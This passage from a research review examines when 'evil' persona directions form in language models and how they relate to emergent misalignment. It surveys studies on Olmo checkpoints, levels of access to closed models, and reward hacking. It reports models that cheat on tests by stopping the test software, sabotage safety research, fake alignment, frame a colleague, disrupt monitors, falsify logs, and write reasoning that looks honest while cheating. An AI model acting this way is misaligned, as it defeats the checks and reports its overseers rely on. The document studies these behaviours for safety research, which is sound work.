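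If two directions are at right angles, no single vector can have a cosine above about 0.71 with both. An early *evil* vector could still contribute to both directions, but only if their other components pointed in partly opposite ways and offset this shared part. Format could plausibly account for those opposing components, because one model was trained to give advice and the other to complete code. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the same training content in the other format cut misalignment by about half on average. Nadaf reports that three misaligned models moved in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on advice, so this doesn't contradict the Olmo result.

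Li and colleagues also found that misalignment is strongest on prompts whose activations, before fine-tuning, are close to those of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A system prompt asking for an evil persona produced no such pattern, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch of persona. If they mean to rule out persona directions, that goes too far, because fine-tuning could push activations towards a villainous persona more strongly on prompts similar to the training prompts. Distance helps predict which prompts will produce bad answers, but it doesn't explain why those answers are malicious instead of merely wrong.

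In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. They reproduced the initial misalignment. About 40 good examples then seemed to remove it, and further bad advice no longer brought it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Length therefore explains the model's apparent resistance to renewed misalignment and much of its rapid recovery, but not the original misalignment.

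They also checked a sudden turn in the LoRA weights that earlier work had taken as a sign of emergent misalignment. The turn appeared in the first round of training but not in later rounds, even though the model's behaviour still changed in those rounds. So an internal change that coincides with misalignment once may have little to do with it.

### The experiment that would join the two lines

Researchers could test the connection directly in Olmo 3 7B, because its pretraining checkpoints are public and Askin and colleagues have already made its assistant emergently misaligned by fine-tuning it on narrow harmful data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have the *evil* vectors from early in pretraining. No published study appears to have combined the two. Nadaf writes that the most valuable measurement still missing is to extract the directions from a base checkpoint or from checkpoints during alignment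 training.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Extract *evil* vectors at many points in pretraining, along with *impolite* and *humorous* vectors for comparison. Nadaf's reckless and cautious speakers would be a good addition, because bad advice may express recklessness more than malice.
2. Fine-tune the assistant on bad medical advice, and a second copy on good advice with the same questions, format and answer length.
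3. Measure how far the bad advice moves the model along each early vector.
4. Repeat the bad fine-tuning while removing early vectors from the activations, and see whether the broad misalignment still develops.

For the third step, let $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ be the change in average activation on a fixed set of unrelated questions after training on bad advice, and $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ the change after training on good advice. With $\hat v_t$ as the *evil* vector from checkpoint $t$, scaled to length 1, the cosine

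$$s_t = \frac{\hat v_t \cdot (\Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}})}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}} \rVert}$$

measures the movement towards *evil* after cancelling the effects of medical fine-tuning in general. It should be clearly larger than the same figure for the comparison traits.

Removing only the earliest *evil* vector would probably achieve little, even if the theory is right. If fine-tuning pushes the activations along the final base model's vector, removing the earliest one would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2}$, or 95 per cent, of the length of the push, because the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.3. A failure to reduce misalignment would therefore be almost uninformative. Researchers could instead remove the span of all the *evil* vectors up to a given checkpoint and extend it step by step. As a control, they could remove a subspace that has the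 same number of directions and carries as much of the model's ordinary activity.

If adding vectors from the first few per cent of pretraining prevented the misalignment, fine-tuning would be using a direction that formed that early. If only vectors from the end of base training worked, the direction would still come from pretraining but would have developed later. If only the assistant's own vector worked, that would suggest the direction came from post-training. In each case, the model would also have to remain able to learn harmless medical advice and write a fictional villain. Otherwise, the intervention might have prevented the misalignment just by damaging the model.

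Differences in coordinates between early checkpoints and the assistant could still hide a connection. To avoid this, researchers could fine-tune the pretraining checkpoints themselves on the same bad advice, so that the vector and the shift come from the same network. Early checkpoints can't answer questions well, but Nadaf's main measure doesn't require them to. It compares the probabilities of prepared misaligned and aligned answers, $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$, to each of $n$ questions $q_i$:

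$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\right]$$

A rise in $M$ means the misaligned answers have become more likely relative to the aligned ones. Interpreting it also requires the good-advice control, because Nadaf found that harmless training data raised the probability of the misaligned answers almost as much as harmful data did.

The experiment would not settle whether the early direction is *necessary* for emergent misalignment in every model. Tice and colleagues could misalign all four of their models despite large differences in pretraining text about AI, and fine-tuning may cause misalignment in other ways in other architectures. But a first result would take little work, because Li and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models and the pretraining checkpoints of the 32B Olmo family are public. Someone could measure how far fine-tuning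 shifted those models along early *evil* vectors before training anything new.

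## What research on closed models cannot test by comparison

Most researchers outside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models, have access only to the finished versions. Dating a direction requires earlier checkpoints, so how much these researchers can learn about its origin depends on how much of the training run the developer shares.

### Three levels of access

With the least access, outsiders send prompts to a finished model through an interface and read its answers. They can ask the model to play a villain and see how well it does. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which is how outside researchers found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. But the activations stay on the company's computers, so outsiders can't extract a persona direction or determine when it formed during training.

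At the middle level of openness, the developer publishes the final weights, as Meta, Google and Alibaba do for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Researchers can extract directions from these models and steer with them. If the developer also publishes the base model, researchers can test whether its directions transfer to the assistant. This comparison can only separate what formed before the end of base training from what formed after it. Nadaf's persona subspace came from a finished Qwen assistant, so its origin remained unknown.

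Researchers can approximate one missing checkpoint, step 0, by filling the same network with random weights. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing the trained network with this random version because several interpretability methods give plausible results even on untrained networks.

Models at the highest level of openness, such as OLMo, Pythia and Apertus, come with checkpoints from the whole pretraining run and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. The table shows which dating tests outsiders can run at each level.

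| Test | Interface only | Final weights, no base model | Final weights and base model | Full run with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a villain on request | Assistant | Assistant | Base model and assistant | Every checkpoint |
| Classifying or steering with a direction | No | Assistant | Base model and assistant | Every checkpoint |
| Transfer and cosine similarity | No | No | Between the two models | Between any two checkpoints |
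| Onset | No | No | Before or after the end of base training | Between neighbouring checkpoints |
| Finding the text behind a change | No | No | No | Yes, if the data are public |

More access to a finished model doesn't make up for missing checkpoints. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (prompts and answers), grey-box access (some internals, such as activations) and white-box access (full access, including the ability to fine-tune). White-box access to a closed model would let an evaluator extract an *evil* vector, but not find out when it formed. In practice, evaluators often get only black-box access, and only for days. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

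Researchers who study only a finished model can also misjudge what a structure is for. Biderman, Khan and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of input. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand how a network classifies things, but researchers then found that they made the network perform worse. Later work on training checkpoints explained this by showing that the neurons were left over from an early stage of training. A persona direction in a finished model could be a similar leftover, although steering would at least show whether the later layers still respond to it.

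### Closed developers have their own checkpoints

These limits apply to outsiders, since closed developers also save checkpoints and sometimes publish what they find in them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes checkpoints from the reinforcement learning (RL) that made the o3 model more capable, before any safety training. As this training went on, the model reasoned more about how it might be graded or monitored. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

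One of these tests strongly pushes the model towards a goal and gives it a chance to falsify a log. Late in capabilities training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs, compared with 0.7 per cent for the released model. An outsider testing only the released model would have seen no sign of the earlier behaviour.

In the same study, OpenAI found no case in which o3 took on a misaligned persona like the one in its GPT-4o experiments. But the researchers looked for such a persona in the model's written reasoning and answers, and did not report measuring a direction in its activations. The model also rarely succeeded at cheating during this part of training, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when RL rewards cheating.

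Outsiders have to take such reports on trust. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes several ways to check them. In the simplest, an outside evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the model's outputs.

The same arrangement could work for persona directions. The evaluator would send the extraction prompts and steering code, and the developer would return steering gains and cosine similarities without releasing any weights. However, Apollo Research is mainly concerned with post-training. Dating the *evil* direction would require the developer to include pretraining checkpoints and run code that reads activations. The evaluator would also need some assurance that the developer had run the tests on the right checkpoints.

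### Reward hacking at Anthropic

One study of reward hacking in a closed model, and the attempts to reproduce it, show what difference access to the model makes. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach. For example, a model that has to write a working program may instead make the test software stop before it checks anything. Because the software reports no failure, the model gets the reward.

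In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's real RL environments that could be passed by cheating. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. The misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*.

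The study compares models before and after they learn to cheat in RL. It also compares two ways of telling them beforehand how to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added after pretraining. It doesn't compare pretraining checkpoints, and its six misalignment tests measure behaviour, not persona directions. The results are therefore consistent with a malicious persona that formed in pretraining and grew stronger during RL, or with one that formed later.

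Inoculation prompting changed what cheating meant but not what earned a reward, so its success suggests that the models already associated cheating with bad character. Comparing models trained with and without the prompt can't show whether that association came from web text, the synthetic documents or earlier chat training.

Outsiders can't even determine what the documents did on their own. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the documents didn't make Anthropic's model more misaligned before RL. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) limits this finding to one set of documents, diluted to 1 per cent of the training text. Anyone could repeat the test if the checkpoints were public.

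### The reproduction on open models

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the result. They used Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models at 20B and 120B. The models had to solve competitive programming problems in an environment with three loopholes.

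In one version, the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, then on 100,000 example conversations, and then with RL. They could start this version from Olmo's base models, but had to start from the finished assistants for GPT-OSS because OpenAI has not released the base models.

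All four models learned to cheat in most of the prompted runs. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat with documents alone. The researchers also accidentally ran a third version that combined the documents with the prompt. The table shows how often the models misbehaved after learning to cheat, in per cent. The prompted rows show the runs with the worst misbehaviour. Ranges cover separate runs.

| Source of the loopholes | Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions | Published average |
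|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 18 | 1–2 | 2.0–2.1 | 4.0–4.3 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 27 | 7 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4 | 18 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 39–65 | 4–10 | 2.5–3.5 | 10.0–12.8 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 15–25 | 9–15 | 2.1–2.7 | 5.7–6.3 |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 44–71 | 2–3 | 3.3–4.4 | 10.1–14.8 |
| Both | Olmo 32B | 16 | 3 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 14 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

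The published averages also cover a set of questions about alignment. They seem too low, because each is the sum of the four test results divided by six. The researchers dropped two of Anthropic's six tests as unsuitable for open models, but apparently still counted them as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the highest average from 14.8 to 22.2 per cent.

Most of the effect comes from the colleague test. In it, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by making it look as if a human portfolio manager broke the rules. A model that has learned to pursue high scores might do this without any general malice. A villain persona should also affect answers to the general questions, but the rates there stayed below 5 per cent. However, training Olmo 32B on insecure code didn't raise those rates much either, so the questions may be insensitive in models of this size.

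Some of the comparisons are also less clear than they look in the table. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even when RL offered no loopholes, so it is uncertain how much of its increase came from cheating. Misalignment in GPT-OSS 120B rose little with the prompt and fell significantly with both sources. The documents alone raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL.

Golechha and colleagues mention a "persona axis" only as a possible explanation for the weak results, and they did not measure persona directions. With just three loopholes, a model can memorize each one, but a more varied set might teach it a general tendency to cheat that lies along this axis.

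The environments, documents and evaluation code for the Olmo runs are public, along with some checkpoints and sample outputs, so others can look for a misaligned persona direction. The training code is not public, but it builds on a public library and the settings are published. The runs with and without loopholes would make a good comparison because the RL is otherwise the same. A researcher could check whether cheating moves the activations towards *evil* vectors from Olmo's pretraining. No one outside Anthropic could do this with its model.

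Activations might also help where a model's written reasoning is unreliable. Some of the Olmo runs included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a stronger penalty, the models still cheated, but more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly. This result comes from only a few runs, but it shows how a test based on a model's reasoning could miss a change of character.

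### Two more attempts, with opposite results

Jose and Stastny got much stronger misalignment from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting prevented it. They then tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after RL it was more misaligned than a model without the documents. The scores of the individual runs did not overlap, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without.

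Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, which appeared in the model after RL. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one. If so, the link between cheating and bad character was already well established. But the experiment began with a finished Llama assistant, so the link could have come from any stage of Meta's training. The same experiment on Olmo checkpoints could show when the link becomes hard to replace.

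In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment in GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. They used more varied loopholes than the UK researchers and let the models discover them during RL. The models came to cheat often, even on some unfamiliar tasks, but otherwise behaved much as before. This counts against the idea that varied loopholes are enough to bring out a misaligned persona.

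Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since supervised fine-tuning on bad examples produced it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious persona. If so, part of the effect in the other studies would come from the documents rather than from ordinary pretraining. The documents aren't always necessary, though, because the Llama model became misaligned with only a description of the tricks in its prompt.

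### What the open runs leave out

Open runs allow better comparisons, but the models differ from frontier models in important ways. None of the families with pretraining checkpoints in the opening table has a model larger than 70 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the two models that most reliably became misaligned after training on insecure code were much larger, so outsiders can't date persona directions in them.

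There are also too few open runs to isolate the cause of a difference between models. Olmo 3 and Apertus differ in their data, tokenizers and post-training. If *evil* vectors transfer better in one than in the other, any of these could be the reason. So could chance, since Biderman and colleagues point out that even broad findings can change with the random seed.

Even checkpoints from the same run differ in more than the amount of training. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), a study of Apertus 8B, notes that the developers changed the mix of training data at 7, 12 and 13.5 trillion tokens. If a direction shifts near one of these points, the new mix may be the cause, and a model with a different schedule might not show the shift.

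An early checkpoint also differs from a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tasks and mathematics, partly because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each weight update) towards the end of a run, and the checkpoints had not reached that stage. An *evil* direction might therefore look different in a model that finished training at 12.6 billion tokens than in Olmo 3's checkpoint at that point.

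The largest gap is in RL, because no open run reproduces a frontier company's production environments. The UK researchers also skipped DPO and any training of the assistant's character, and Jose and Stastny's RL lasted only 24 steps on 103 problems. In Olmo 3, the last RL stage hardly changed the effect of the *evil* vectors, but this is weak evidence about a model like o3, whose reasoning changed considerably during RL.

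### What carries over to frontier models

Closed frontier models probably also have an *evil* direction before post-training. Olmo 3 and Apertus both acquired one from predicting text, despite very different training data, and frontier models also start by predicting huge amounts of text. OpenAI's finding of a toxic persona feature in GPT-4o also supports this.

Researchers can't apply Olmo 3's onset date to closed models, because they don't know whether it depends on the number of tokens or on the share of training. In Olmo 3, *evil* appears after 12.6 billion tokens, or 0.22 per cent of training. For a frontier model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same number of tokens would be 0.04 per cent of training, while the same share would be 66 billion tokens. A larger model might also learn the direction from less text, which would make both token counts too high.

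The effects of particular post-training stages are even harder to generalize to closed models. Olmo's drop in steerability at DPO depends on Ai2's preference data, and a company with different data could see the drop at another stage or not at all. *Evil* vectors from early pretraining transfer weakly in both Olmo 3 and Apertus, so a frontier company should test such a vector on its own checkpoints before assuming it will detect or control the same trait in the finished assistant.
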